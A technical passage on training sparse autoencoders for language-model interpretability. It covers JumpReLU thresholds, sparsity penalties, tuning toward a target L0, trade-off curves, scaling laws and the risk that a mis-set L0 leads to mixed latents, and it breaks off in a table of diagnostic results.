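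All of these take little compute to correct. L0 can only fall as $\theta$ rises, so a bisection search on about a million held-out tokens quickly finds the threshold that gives the target. L0 should then be checked on a second held-out sample. If it still differs between types of text, such as code and English prose, one threshold cannot give the target on both, and it is better to report L0 for each.

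### JumpReLU and straight-through gradients

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and learns it during training. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, combine it with a penalty on the number of active latents. With $a_j$ for the pre-activation of latent $j$,

$$z_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j [a_j > \theta_j]$$

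The penalty is $\lambda$ times L0. Each active latent adds $\lambda$ whatever its size, so shrinking it while it stays active doesn't lower the penalty. In the toy SAE at $\lambda = 0.4$, the best code would use latents 3 and 4 at their full values of 1.0 and 2.0, with no error and a penalty of 0.8.

The difficulty is in training the thresholds. A tiny change in $\theta_j$ has no effect on a token unless its pre-activation lies right at the threshold, so the gradient for a single token is zero almost everywhere. But the average loss over all tokens changes smoothly, because a small rise in $\theta_j$ switches the latent off on a small share of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope:

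$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_j} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_j \mid a_j = \theta_j] - \lambda\big)\, p_j(\theta_j), \qquad I_j = 2\theta_j\, w_j \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

Here $p_j(\theta_j)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and $\hat{x}$ includes latent $j$ at half strength when its pre-activation is exactly $\theta_j$. $I_j$ is the increase in squared error from switching the latent off. Gradient descent raises the threshold when this increase averages less than $\lambda$ and lowers it when the average is greater, so the threshold settles where switching off a barely active latent would add $\lambda$ to the squared error on average. When the rest of the reconstruction has no error along $w_j$, the increase is $\theta_j^2$, so a $\lambda$ of 0.0025 would lead to a threshold of about 0.05.

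The training code estimates this slope from a batch with a straight-through estimator. The forward pass applies the true step function. In the backward pass, the code changes the step's derivative with respect to $\theta_j$ from zero to $-1/\varepsilon$ for pre-activations within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold and leaves it at zero elsewhere. The batch average then estimates the slope from the tokens near the threshold.

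The bandwidth $\varepsilon$ has to be a compromise, because a narrow window contains few tokens and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one includes tokens too far from the threshold and biases the estimates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a narrow bandwidth of 0.001 on inputs with a mean squared norm of 1. A latent that is active on one token in 1,000 is active about four times in a batch of 4,096 tokens. If its activations were spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1, one would fall in the window about every 25 batches.

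The L0 penalty has a direct gradient only for the thresholds, which can take a long time to rise. The recipe starts them at 0.001 and trains their logarithms with a learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-5}$. When gradients are steady, the Adam optimiser moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Raising a threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 would then take at least $\ln(50)/(7 \times 10^{-5})$, or about 56,000 steps, which is about 230 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step.

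This rough estimate fits Decode Research's guide, which recommends training on two billion tokens or more with this loss. If L0 has not fallen by the end of training, the guide suggests a larger bandwidth and possibly a higher initial threshold. Both are in units of the pre-activations, so one project's values apply only to inputs scaled the same way.

### Why a coefficient does not carry over

Input scale is the simplest reason the same $\lambda$ gives a different L0 at another layer. Multiplying the inputs by $c$ multiplies the squared error by $c^2$ and the sum of activations by $c$, but leaves the number of active latents unchanged. To keep the same latents active, an L1 coefficient must therefore grow by a factor of $c$, and an L0 coefficient by $c^2$. If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, scale alone makes its L0 coefficient 100 times as large.

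Normalising the inputs removes this effect, but $\lambda$ still sets how much error a latent must remove to stay active. The fiftieth latent may remove plenty of error at a layer that needs many directions per token, but almost none at a simpler layer. A wider SAE has more specialised latents, which changes how much error each one removes. Longer training also changes this, and gives slow thresholds more time to rise.

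Bussmann and colleagues list the JumpReLU coefficients they chose to match three values of L0 on two models. The SAEs had 12,288 latents for GPT-2 small and 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B.

| Model | L0 of 16 | L0 of 32 | L0 of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.004 | 0.0018 | 0.0008 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

If we interpolate between these values, the coefficient that gives an L0 of 16 on GPT-2 small would give about 35 on Gemma 2 2B. The ratios between the rows are 5, 2.8 and 1.25, so no single factor would convert coefficients between the models across this range. If the models differed only in scale, the three ratios would be equal. Halving L0 takes a coefficient about 2.2 times as large on GPT-2 small and four to five times as large on Gemma.

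### Penalising the distance from a target L0

Bussmann and colleagues call it a major drawback of JumpReLU that users cannot set L0 directly and have to search for a coefficient. This is true of the linear penalty. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already described an alternative, which penalises the distance from a target $L^\star$:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{L_0}{L^\star} - 1\right)^2$$

The same straight-through estimator works with this penalty. The final L0 values were close to their targets with $\lambda = 1$ on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B after layer 20, and the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity was similar to the linear penalty's.

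McDougall and colleagues use a quadratic penalty for Gemma Scope 2 with a different prefactor:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\,(L_0 - L^\star)^2$$

With the factor $2/L^\star$, the penalty's gradient matches that of the linear penalty when L0 is 1.25 times the target, not at twice the target, where the paper says they roughly match. The derivative with respect to L0 is $4\lambda(L_0 - L^\star)/L^\star$, which is $4\lambda$ at twice the target, whereas the linear penalty has a derivative of $\lambda$ everywhere. A prefactor of $1/(2L^\star)$ would give exactly $\lambda$ at twice the target, so the formula may contain an error, but the paper does not make clear which version the training code used. It also gives no value for $\lambda$. Anyone who reimplements this penalty should choose one prefactor, record it, and tune $\lambda$ for it.

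For a target of 50, the same $\lambda$ makes the penalty 100 times as strong with the prefactor $2/L^\star$ as in the version from *Jumping Ahead*. He et al. report a $\lambda$ of 1.0 but do not give the formula for their target penalty, so the value is hard to reuse.

A quadratic penalty normally leaves L0 slightly above the target, because it has no slope at the target itself while one more latent would still reduce the error. If that latent would reduce the squared error by $m$, the *Jumping Ahead* version settles at about

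$$L_0 - L^\star = \frac{m\,(L^\star)^2}{2\lambda}.$$

With $m = 0.002$, a target of 50 and $\lambda = 1$, L0 ends 2.5 (5%) above the target. Doubling $\lambda$ would halve the gap. A steady gap therefore needs a larger $\lambda$, while a gap that is still closing only needs more training.

This calculation assumes that the code averages L0 over the batch before squaring. Squaring each token's count first gives a different penalty, because

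$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - L^\star)^2\big] = (\mathbb{E}[\ell] - L^\star)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of active latents on one token. The variance term pulls every token towards the same count, which removes some of the flexibility that JumpReLU has over TopK. Both papers write the penalty for a single token, so it is worth checking what a given codebase does.

Setting a target in the loss does not guarantee that the run reaches it. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the *Jumping Ahead* version with a target of 256 and added random noise before the thresholds. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203, because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30% too high. Ordinary training does not add this noise, so these misses are larger than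 most users should expect. The misses also distorted comparisons of reconstruction quality, since SAEs with more active latents tended to reconstruct better. The paper therefore restricted its analysis to SAEs with an L0 between 240 and 320.

### Sparsity warm-up and k-annealing

Most recipes with a sparsity penalty raise its coefficient $\lambda$ linearly from zero. A strong penalty on an untrained SAE can switch latents off before they have learned anything useful, and Decode Research recommends a warm-up to avoid dead latents. The number of warm-up tokens varies widely between recipes.

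| Recipe | Warm-up steps | Tokens per step | Warm-up tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode Research, L1 sample run | 1,500 | 4,096 | 6 million |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 10,000 | 4,096 | 41 million |
| He and colleagues | 2,000 | 20,480 | 41 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | 50,000 | 4,096 | 205 million |

A warm-up of 205 million tokens would take up about a fifth of a one-billion-token run, and a 200-million-token pilot run would end before the penalty reached full strength. The 8-billion-token runs in *Jumping Ahead* used a warm-up that lasted only 0.5% of training.

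Gradually lowering $k$ from a larger starting value, known as k-annealing, has a similar effect with TopK and BatchTopK. McDougall and colleagues also gradually lower a target L0 when training SAEs that cover several layers. They build these from trained single-layer SAEs, whose combined L0 is higher than the final target, and lower the target over 50,000 steps to keep training stable.

MSE normally rises while the penalty tightens or $k$ falls, because the SAE has fewer active latents to rebuild each activation with. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to fully trained SAEs on GPT-4 implies a normalised error of about 0.34 at $k = 128$ and 0.42 at $k = 32$, a rise of about a quarter even if training had converged at both values.

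Error curves from this phase are therefore no evidence about convergence. A rising MSE does not mean that training has failed, and a flat one may only mean that learning is reducing the error as fast as higher sparsity is increasing it. JumpReLU thresholds can take many more steps to adjust to the full penalty after the warm-up ends, so it is safer to wait until L0 has levelled off before judging convergence.

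Some recipes never hold the coefficient constant. Decode Research also supports Anthropic's variant of the JumpReLU penalty, which uses a tanh function and has a coefficient that rises over the entire run. Only the final MSE is measured at the full penalty, so the earlier curve cannot show whether more training at that penalty would help. Checking this requires extra training steps with the coefficient held at its final value.

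### Hitting a target L0

With TopK, the user sets $k$ to the target. With BatchTopK, the user does the same and then calibrates the inference threshold. With the quadratic penalty, one pilot run is usually enough to check whether $\lambda$ is strong enough to close the gap. The L1 penalty and the linear L0 penalty require a search:

1. Fix the layer, width, input scaling, batch size and learning rate, then run three pilots with coefficients that differ by factors of about three. The L0 values should lie on both sides of the target.
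2. Let each pilot run well past the warm-up. For L1, 100 million tokens may be enough. For JumpReLU with the slow thresholds described above, 300 to 500 million is safer.
3. Interpolate between the two pilots closest to the target, using the logarithms of both L0 and $\lambda$.
4. Run one pilot for longer to measure how much L0 still drifts, and correct the target for it.
5. Start the full run and check L0 on held-out text, with the same token mask and thresholds that users will have.

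For pilots with coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and final L0 values $L_1$ and $L_2$, the third step is

$$\ln \lambda = \ln \lambda_1 + \frac{\ln (L^\star / L_1)}{\ln (L_2 / L_1)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}.$$

Gao and colleagues also interpolated on logarithmic axes when they compared methods that cannot set L0 exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann's group used coefficients of 0.005 for an L0 of 32 and 0.001 for an L0 of 64. With these as pilots, the formula gives a coefficient of about 0.0018 for a target of 50. Interpolating the raw numbers would give 0.00275, which corresponds to an L0 of only 41 on the logarithmic line. On GPT-2 small, the same target needs a coefficient of about 0.0011.

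The drift correction in step 4 is a ratio. If L0 is 60 at the end of a short pilot and 52 at the end of a longer one with the same coefficient, it has fallen by 13%, so a final L0 of 50 requires an L0 of about 58 in the short pilots. This assumes that the drift is similar for nearby coefficients and that L0 has levelled off by the end of the longer pilot.

How closely L0 must match its target depends on the smallest difference in error that matters. Near $k = 50$, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies that a 5% change in L0 changes the normalised error by about 0.8%. Keeping L0 within 5% of the target is therefore reasonable when differences of a few percent matter, but too loose for comparing two methods whose errors differ by 1%. Staying within 5% requires setting the sparsity coefficient to within about 6% on GPT-2 small and about 12% on Gemma 2 2B.

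If L0 leaves the target band late in a run, changing $\lambda$ will bring it back, but the SAE then has to adapt to the new penalty, so any judgement about convergence has to start again from the point where L0 levels off.

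## Tracing the trade-off curve and comparing runs on it

A run that holds its target L0 produces one pair of numbers, such as an FVU of 0.24 at an L0 of 64. You can't tell from that pair alone whether the SAE is any good, because another run might have reached a lower error at the same L0. The trade-off curve gives the lowest error that one training method reaches at each L0, for a fixed width and token budget.

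### Running the sweep

You can trace the curve by training one SAE at each of several target L0 values while keeping the layer, width, data and token budget fixed. You then measure FVU and delta loss for every SAE on the same held-out text and plot both against the measured L0, with logarithmic axes. McDougall and colleagues traced their curves for Gemma 3 this way, and their release includes SAEs at target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150 for four layers of each model.

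On logarithmic axes the curve is close to a straight line over a moderate range, so a few runs are enough to trace it. For a target of 64, runs at 32, 64 and 128 give the local slope and show whether the line bends. Tracing the curve from 16 to 256 takes about five runs. An extra run with a different random seed is also worthwhile, because a gap between two methods means little if two seeds of the same method differ by as much.

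Each point on the curve takes a full training run, but all the SAEs in a sweep can train on one stream of activations. They then train on the same data, and the sweep takes less time, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that generating activations often takes up much of a run. Training a single TopK SAE and changing $k$ afterwards is not a substitute for separate runs. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the error fell as $k$ increased to slightly above its training value, then rose substantially. Another dictionary trained for the new $k$ might do better.

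All points must also be equally close to convergence. If the run at an L0 of 32 has converged and the run at 128 has not, the curve will look too flat and understate how much the extra active latents reduce error. A rough check is to compare each SAE's error halfway through training with its error at the end. If some errors fell by 1% over the second half and others by 6%, the shape of the curve partly reflects unfinished training. Error that rises with L0 is a clearer warning, because at least one of those runs must have trained badly.

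*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) includes a sweep of this kind, with JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12.

| Width | L0 | MSE | Delta loss (nats) | Latents active on the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 19 | 3.34 | 0.579 | 62% |
| 4,096 | 38 | 2.62 | 0.365 | 76% |
| 4,096 | 75 | 1.98 | 0.221 | 88% |
| 16,384 | 19 | 2.95 | 0.450 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 38 | 2.30 | 0.280 | 52% |
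| 16,384 | 68 | 1.85 | 0.195 | 51% |
| 65,536 | 19 | 2.69 | 0.378 | 22% |
| 65,536 | 36 | 2.15 | 0.241 | 27% |
| 65,536 | 70 | 1.71 | 0.168 | 24% |

The MSE is in raw units, but dividing every value by the same baseline would turn it into FVU without changing any slope. At a width of 4,096, MSE falls roughly as L0 to the power −0.38 and delta loss as L0 to the power −0.70, so doubling L0 cuts MSE by about 23% and delta loss by about 38%. The evaluation computed delta loss in steps of 1/64 nat, so differences smaller than about 0.016 nat carry little information.

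### A scaling law for width and sparsity

Gao's group fitted a formula to TopK SAEs that they had trained to convergence on GPT-4's residual stream. It predicts the normalised error from the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

The fit gives −0.50 for $\alpha$, 0.26 for $\beta_k$, −0.017 for $\beta_n$, −0.042 for $\gamma$, −1.32 for $\zeta$ and −0.085 for $\eta$.

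The first term is the part of the error that more latents can remove. At a fixed $k$ it is a power law in $n$ with exponent $\beta_n + \gamma \ln k$, which is −0.16 at $k = 32$ and −0.22 at $k = 128$. Because $\gamma$ is negative, this term falls faster with width when more latents are active. The second term, about $0.27\,k^{-0.085}$, does not depend on width. It is the irreducible error, which according to the fit would remain however many latents the SAE had.

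| Width $n$ | $k$ | First term | Irreducible term | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.42 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.36 |

At $k = 32$ and the smaller width, nearly half of the error is irreducible. Using eight times as many latents lowers the total error from 0.42 to 0.36, about the same reduction as raising $k$ from 32 to 88 in the smaller SAE.

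The "irreducible" error term can't be literally irreducible, because an SAE with enough latents could reconstruct any activation perfectly. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need the term, but added it because the fit was much worse without it. They suggest that activations contain a range of components, some with plenty of structure and some closer to noise. As a model of noise, they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors and found that the error fell with width to the power −0.04. For GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions, the exponent was about −0.26. Doubling the width would thus remove about 16% of the error on real activations and under 3% on noise. The error from a noise-like component would therefore look almost constant over any range of widths that is practical to train.

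The constants apply to GPT-4 SAEs with small $k$. Between $k = 32$ and $k = 128$ at a width of 131,072, the formula gives a slope of about −0.16, less than half as steep as the slopes on Gemma 2 2B. The formula also breaks down as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions. On GPT-2 small, the trends began to bend at around $k = 256$ and bent much more at 512, where many latents were active on a large share of tokens.

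The Gemma sweep in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* shows the same breakdown at an L0 of around 640. At a width of 4,096, extending the straight line through the sparser points gives an MSE of about 0.9, but the measured value is 0.12. The order of the widths also reverses, with the widest SAE at a higher MSE of 0.26. The active latents help explain this, since they make up 25.6%, 7.0% and 1.7% of the three widths, or about 1,100 latents in each SAE. All three SAEs apparently settled on a small set of latents that are active much of the time, and the extra width went unused. A sweep that mixes this range with the sparse one will give a misleading slope for both.

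### Comparing two runs with different L0

Two runs rarely land on exactly the same L0. If one method has points on both sides of the other's L0, interpolate between them on logarithmic axes, as in the search for a sparsity coefficient. With errors $E_1$ and $E_2$ at L0 values $L_1$ and $L_2$, the estimate at $L^\star$ is

$$\ln E(L^\star) = \ln E_1 + \frac{\ln(L^\star/L_1)}{\ln(L_2/L_1)}\,\ln\frac{E_2}{E_1}.$$

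Using logarithms matters when the points are far apart. Interpolating in logarithms between the formula's values at $k = 32$ and $k = 128$ estimates the error at $k = 64$ to within 0.2% of the formula's value, whereas interpolating the raw numbers overestimates it by more than 4%.

In the Gemma table, for example, the densest SAE with a width of 16,384 has an MSE of 1.85, which is 7% lower than the 1.98 of the densest SAE with a width of 4,096. But the wider SAE also has a lower L0, at 68 against 75. Interpolating the narrower SAE's curve to an L0 of 68 gives an MSE of about 2.06, so the gap at equal L0 is 10%. The same correction increases the gap in delta loss from 12% to 18%.

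If there is only one run nearby, correct it by the local slope $s$ of the curve:

$$E(L^\star) \approx E_1 \left(\frac{L^\star}{L_1}\right)^{s}$$

An FVU of 0.240 at an L0 of 70 corresponds to about 0.243 at an L0 of 64 with the slope of −0.16 from the GPT-4 formula, and to about 0.248 with a slope of −0.37, which is closer to the one on Gemma 2 2B. Another run with an FVU of 0.245 at 64 would be worse under the first slope and better under the second, so the slope should come from a sweep on the same model and layer. Neither method is safe to extrapolate with far beyond the L0 values in the sweep.

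Even a 1% mismatch in L0 can matter when the differences in error between runs are small. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* matched its new SAEs to their JumpReLU starting points within that margin, and their MSE was at most about 1.4% lower in the sparse range. At a slope of −0.37, a 1% difference in L0 changes the error by about 0.4%, a noticeable part of that gain.

### Which sparsity methods have the better curve

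Most of the direct comparisons date from 2024, and training recipes have changed since. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with L1-penalty SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Gated SAEs recovered more loss at the same L0 at every site tested, and needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. The L1 SAEs had 50% more latents to offset the extra compute of a Gated update, which made the comparison harder for the Gated SAEs. On Gemma-7B, the Gated SAEs had about 131,000 latents.

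Gao and colleagues compared training methods on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a better trade-off curve than L1 and ProLU (an early method with a threshold for each latent), and one comparable to Gated's. With 131,072 latents, TopK also had the lowest delta loss for a given L0. At an L0 of 128, its lead over L1 grew with the number of latents.

In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) used the same layer, 24,576 latents and L0 values from 8 to 128. Their Switch SAE divides the latents among several small SAEs and sends each activation to only one of them. At equal width, TopK did best, followed closely by Switch, which did mostly better than Gated and L1 SAEs.

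JumpReLU's position on the curve is less certain. McDougall's group chose it in 2025 partly because earlier work had found it "a slight Pareto improvement over other approaches", meaning lower error at the same L0. But in a 2026 comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, JumpReLU did worse than BatchTopK. They trained cross-layer transcoders with 32,768 latents, of which the TopK variants used 360 per token. At inference, BatchTopK had an FVU of 29.0%, up from 27.0% during training because of the switch to fixed thresholds. JumpReLU had an FVU of 32.2%, even though it never got down to the target L0 and so used more latents. Their own method, which shares one budget of active latents across layers, did best. However, these were transcoders rather than residual-stream SAEs, and 41% of the JumpReLU latents were dead, compared with about 3% for the TopK variants.

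Reported gains over L1 are about the same for Gated SAEs and for end-to-end training, which optimises the SAE for the model's output instead of for the activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nobody has run a matched comparison of the two or tested whether combining them would add their gains together.

For residual-stream SAEs, the evidence against a plain L1 penalty is strong, since it had the worse trade-off curve in several independent comparisons. The evidence doesn't settle how TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU rank, and the differences between them are small enough that tuning or dead latents could reverse them. It is reasonable to choose among these three by how easily each holds its target L0.

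### When MSE and delta loss disagree

Unlike MSE, delta loss depends on the direction of an error as well as its size. For a small reconstruction error $e = \hat{x} - x$, the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} F e,$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly the predictions respond to a change in each direction. If two SAEs make errors of the same shape and one makes larger ones, MSE and KL divergence rank them the same way. This would explain why MSE tracks delta loss within a family of SAEs that differ only in width. The rankings can disagree when one method's errors lie in different directions from the other's.

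Suppose 90% of the variance lies along direction 1 and 10% along direction 2, and predictions are ten times as sensitive to errors along direction 2. SAE A misses 10% of the variance along direction 1 and 20% along direction 2, for an FVU of 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. SAE B misses 5% and 50%, for an FVU of 0.045 + 0.05 = 0.095. B has the lower FVU, but weighting the second error by ten gives 0.29 for A and 0.545 for B, so B damages the predictions almost twice as much.

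Gao's group found several cases on GPT-2 small where reconstruction error didn't match the effect on the model's predictions. The first token in a sequence had a lower normalised error than later tokens, yet replacing its activation with the reconstruction harmed predictions more, probably because later tokens depend on it through attention. In the last two layers, normalised error improved while delta loss continued to get worse. Using a larger $k$ than in training also worsened MSE much more than it worsened the model's predictions.

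In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) force each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have a dot product of one. They combined this constraint with p-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and gradually moves it closer to a count of active latents. On Pythia-160M, the combination explained more variance than p-annealing alone across most sparsity levels, but p-annealing alone recovered slightly more loss at the sparsest settings.

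Delta loss and FVU are especially likely to rank SAEs differently when one was trained end-to-end and another on MSE. End-to-end training minimises the KL divergence directly, which gives an SAE an advantage on delta loss, while training on MSE gives it an advantage on FVU, so a comparison needs both curves. If the rankings still differ at matched L0, delta loss is the better guide for work that runs the language model on reconstructions. A lower curve on either metric does not by itself show that the features are better.

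### How comparisons go wrong

Dead latents make an SAE narrower than its nominal width. In the experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, 41% of JumpReLU's latents were dead, which left about 19,000 of 32,768. If the GPT-4 formula applied to these transcoders, which is a rough assumption, this loss would raise the error at $k = 128$ by about 7%. The gap between JumpReLU and BatchTopK at inference was 11%, so much of it could come from dead latents rather than the activation function. Dead latents could also explain part of the improvement in the curve from aligned training, which Brzozowski and Chung tested at widths from about 4,000 to 65,000. At the smallest width, about 20% of the latents in their standard ReLU SAEs were dead, compared with almost none under the constraint. Aligned training therefore helps users who would otherwise do nothing about dead latents, but the gain may be smaller for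 those who already prevent them in other ways.

Researchers usually spend more effort tuning a new method than the baseline, which can bias the comparison. Gao and colleagues guarded against this by trying four learning rates and five coefficients for their L1 SAEs, and by checking that the L1 SAEs had no more dead latents than TopK. Zhuo and colleagues found JumpReLU sensitive to its coefficient, because many latents died if L0 fell too quickly. One poorly chosen setting can make such a method look worse than it is, so researchers should report how many settings they tried for each method.

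The token budget affects both axes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained L1 SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B using different amounts of data. With the same coefficient, L0 fell from 1,400 with 5 million tokens to 1,290 with 500 million, while loss recovered rose from 0.993 to 0.995. That small rise cut the unrecovered part by more than a quarter, from 0.7% to 0.5%, with 8% fewer active latents. These L0 values are far higher than most users want, but runs at lower values can be compared the same way, by matching token budgets first and then L0.

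Comparing SAEs at equal compute can rank them differently from comparing them at equal width. Mudide and colleagues found that Switch SAEs outperformed TopK when both used the same compute per activation, which allowed the Switch SAEs up to eight times as many latents in total. With the same total number of latents, Switch SAEs did worse than TopK. The equal-compute comparison shows which architecture makes better use of training compute, while the equal-width comparison shows how well each can do with a dictionary of a given size.

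Normalisation can change the ranking even when everything else matches. The few activations with extreme norms can put nearly all the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Let $w_1$ be that direction's share of the variance. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_1 + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_1$ is the unexplained share along that direction and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained share of everything else. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the first component. When they rescaled the inputs so that all directions had similar variance, the error outside that component fell by 39%, but the total error became 2.4 times as large. Total FVU would pick the standard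 SAE, although the other one reconstructs most directions better.

The choice of scale alone can produce this effect. For one of the GPT-2 SAEs that Gao's group released, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the first component was 10.9 times the total FVU on raw activations, but only 1.03 times on the normalised activations the SAE was trained on. Dropping extreme activations also lowers the ratio. For a set of released Qwen SAEs, removing the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms cut it from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. Excluding only the first token is not always enough, since on Qwen 2.5 7B the first component still held 99.7% of the variance without it. Computing $w_1$ on the masked evaluation set is therefore worthwhile before comparing FVU values. If $w_1$ is above about one half, the comparison should also include the FVU outside the first component.

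## Choosing the number of active latents

A trade-off curve gives the error at each L0, but it doesn't determine which L0 to choose. Researchers disagree about whether there is a correct L0. Some treat it as a free choice that depends on how the SAE will be used and how many active latents its users can examine. Others hold that each layer has a correct L0 for a given width, and that an SAE trained far from it learns the wrong latents.

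### L0 as a free choice

The curve that Cunningham and colleagues found is smooth, with no knee, which supports the first view. If there were a definite number of features per token, the error might fall quickly up to that number and slowly beyond it. The evidence is limited because their curve comes from the first-layer MLP rather than the residual stream, and they say that confirming the conclusion would take many more experiments.

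Releases with several L0 values, such as Gemma Scope 2 with its targets of 10, 50 and 150, let the user choose. A 500-token document produces about 5,000 latent activations at an L0 of 10 and 75,000 at 150, so someone who reads latents by hand has good reason to prefer the sparser SAE. That reasoning assumes the sparser SAE describes the same activations more briefly by leaving out the less important features.

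### Why a low L0 can reward the wrong latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) dispute that assumption. They argue that when an SAE has too few active latents, its latents also change direction and mix several features, because mixing lowers the reconstruction error.

Their proof includes an example with two perpendicular features, each of strength 1 when present. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of tokens, both features appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%. The SAE can use only one latent per token. If latent 1 points exactly along feature 1, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses feature 2 on every token in the second group, which gives an average squared error of 0.4.

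Now tilt latent 1 towards feature 2 by an angle $\theta$. The average error becomes

$$0.4\,\sin^2\theta + 0.4\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

For a small tilt, the error on tokens with feature 1 alone grows in proportion to $\theta^2$, while the error on tokens with both features falls in proportion to $2\theta$, so some tilt always helps. The average error is lowest at about 32 degrees, where it is 0.15. If latent 2 can move as well, it can point halfway between the features and bring the error to zero, but then no latent represents feature 2 by itself.

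Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the proof to any number of features. If some tokens contain more features than the SAE can use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it. The proof assumes perpendicular features, an encoder that mirrors the decoder, and no biases.

They also trained SAEs on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. One dataset had five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One of the features was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 (BatchTopK allows fractional values). The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlation was negative, the latents picked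 up a negative component, and when there was no correlation, they didn't mix features. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

The proof doesn't explain the negative mixing because it assumes an SAE without biases. In that case, tilting a latent towards a feature that sometimes co-occurs with its own always lowers the error. The SAEs in the experiments have a decoder bias, which can supply each feature's average contribution. The latents then only have to account for departures from that average, which would explain why the mixing follows the sign of the correlation.

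A larger dataset had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE reached an MSE of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features as its fixed directions had an MSE of 4.88. A comparison of trade-off curves would therefore have favoured the wrong dictionary, which had 44% less error. Mixing also weakens the evidence from the missing knee. It reduces the error most where L0 is too low, so a trained SAE's curve bends less sharply at the true L0 than the true dictionary's curve would.

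Setting L0 too high also caused mixing. With 18 active latents for 11 features, many different sets of directions can reconstruct an input equally well, so the autoencoder can reach low error without learning the correct ones. Many latents were still correct at 18, but at 5 every latent was affected.

SAEs also recover better from starting at a high L0 than from starting at a low one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 over 25,000 steps and held it there for 5,000 more, the SAE learned the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11 on the same schedule, many latents were still wrong at the end. Lowering k during training, as the usual annealing schedule does, is therefore safer than raising it.

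### A diagnostic from the decoder directions

The true L0 of a language model's activations is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measurement that needs only the SAE's weights. If many latents absorb part of the same frequent feature, their directions become more alike. The diagnostic averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(w_i, w_j) \rvert$$

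If two otherwise perpendicular latents each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature, their cosine similarity is 0.09. On the 50-feature dataset, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For an SAE with only 25 latents, it was lowest near 7.6, which is the L0 of the 25 most frequent features. The correct L0 is therefore lower for a narrower SAE.

Even random directions have some similarity, averaging about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.017 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. Differences in $c_{\text{dec}}$ between SAEs with the same layer and width are therefore more informative than any single value. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, but a random sample of a few thousand latents gives a good estimate. Dead latents are best left out because their directions have no effect on the reconstruction.

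Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the diagnostic on two language models and compared it with sparse probing, in which a classifier predicts a label for a text using only a few latents, such as 16. The probing benchmark contains more than 100 such tasks.

| Model and layer | Method | Training tokens | Where $c_{\text{dec}}$ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | 500 million | Clear minimum, with the steep rise starting below about 200 |
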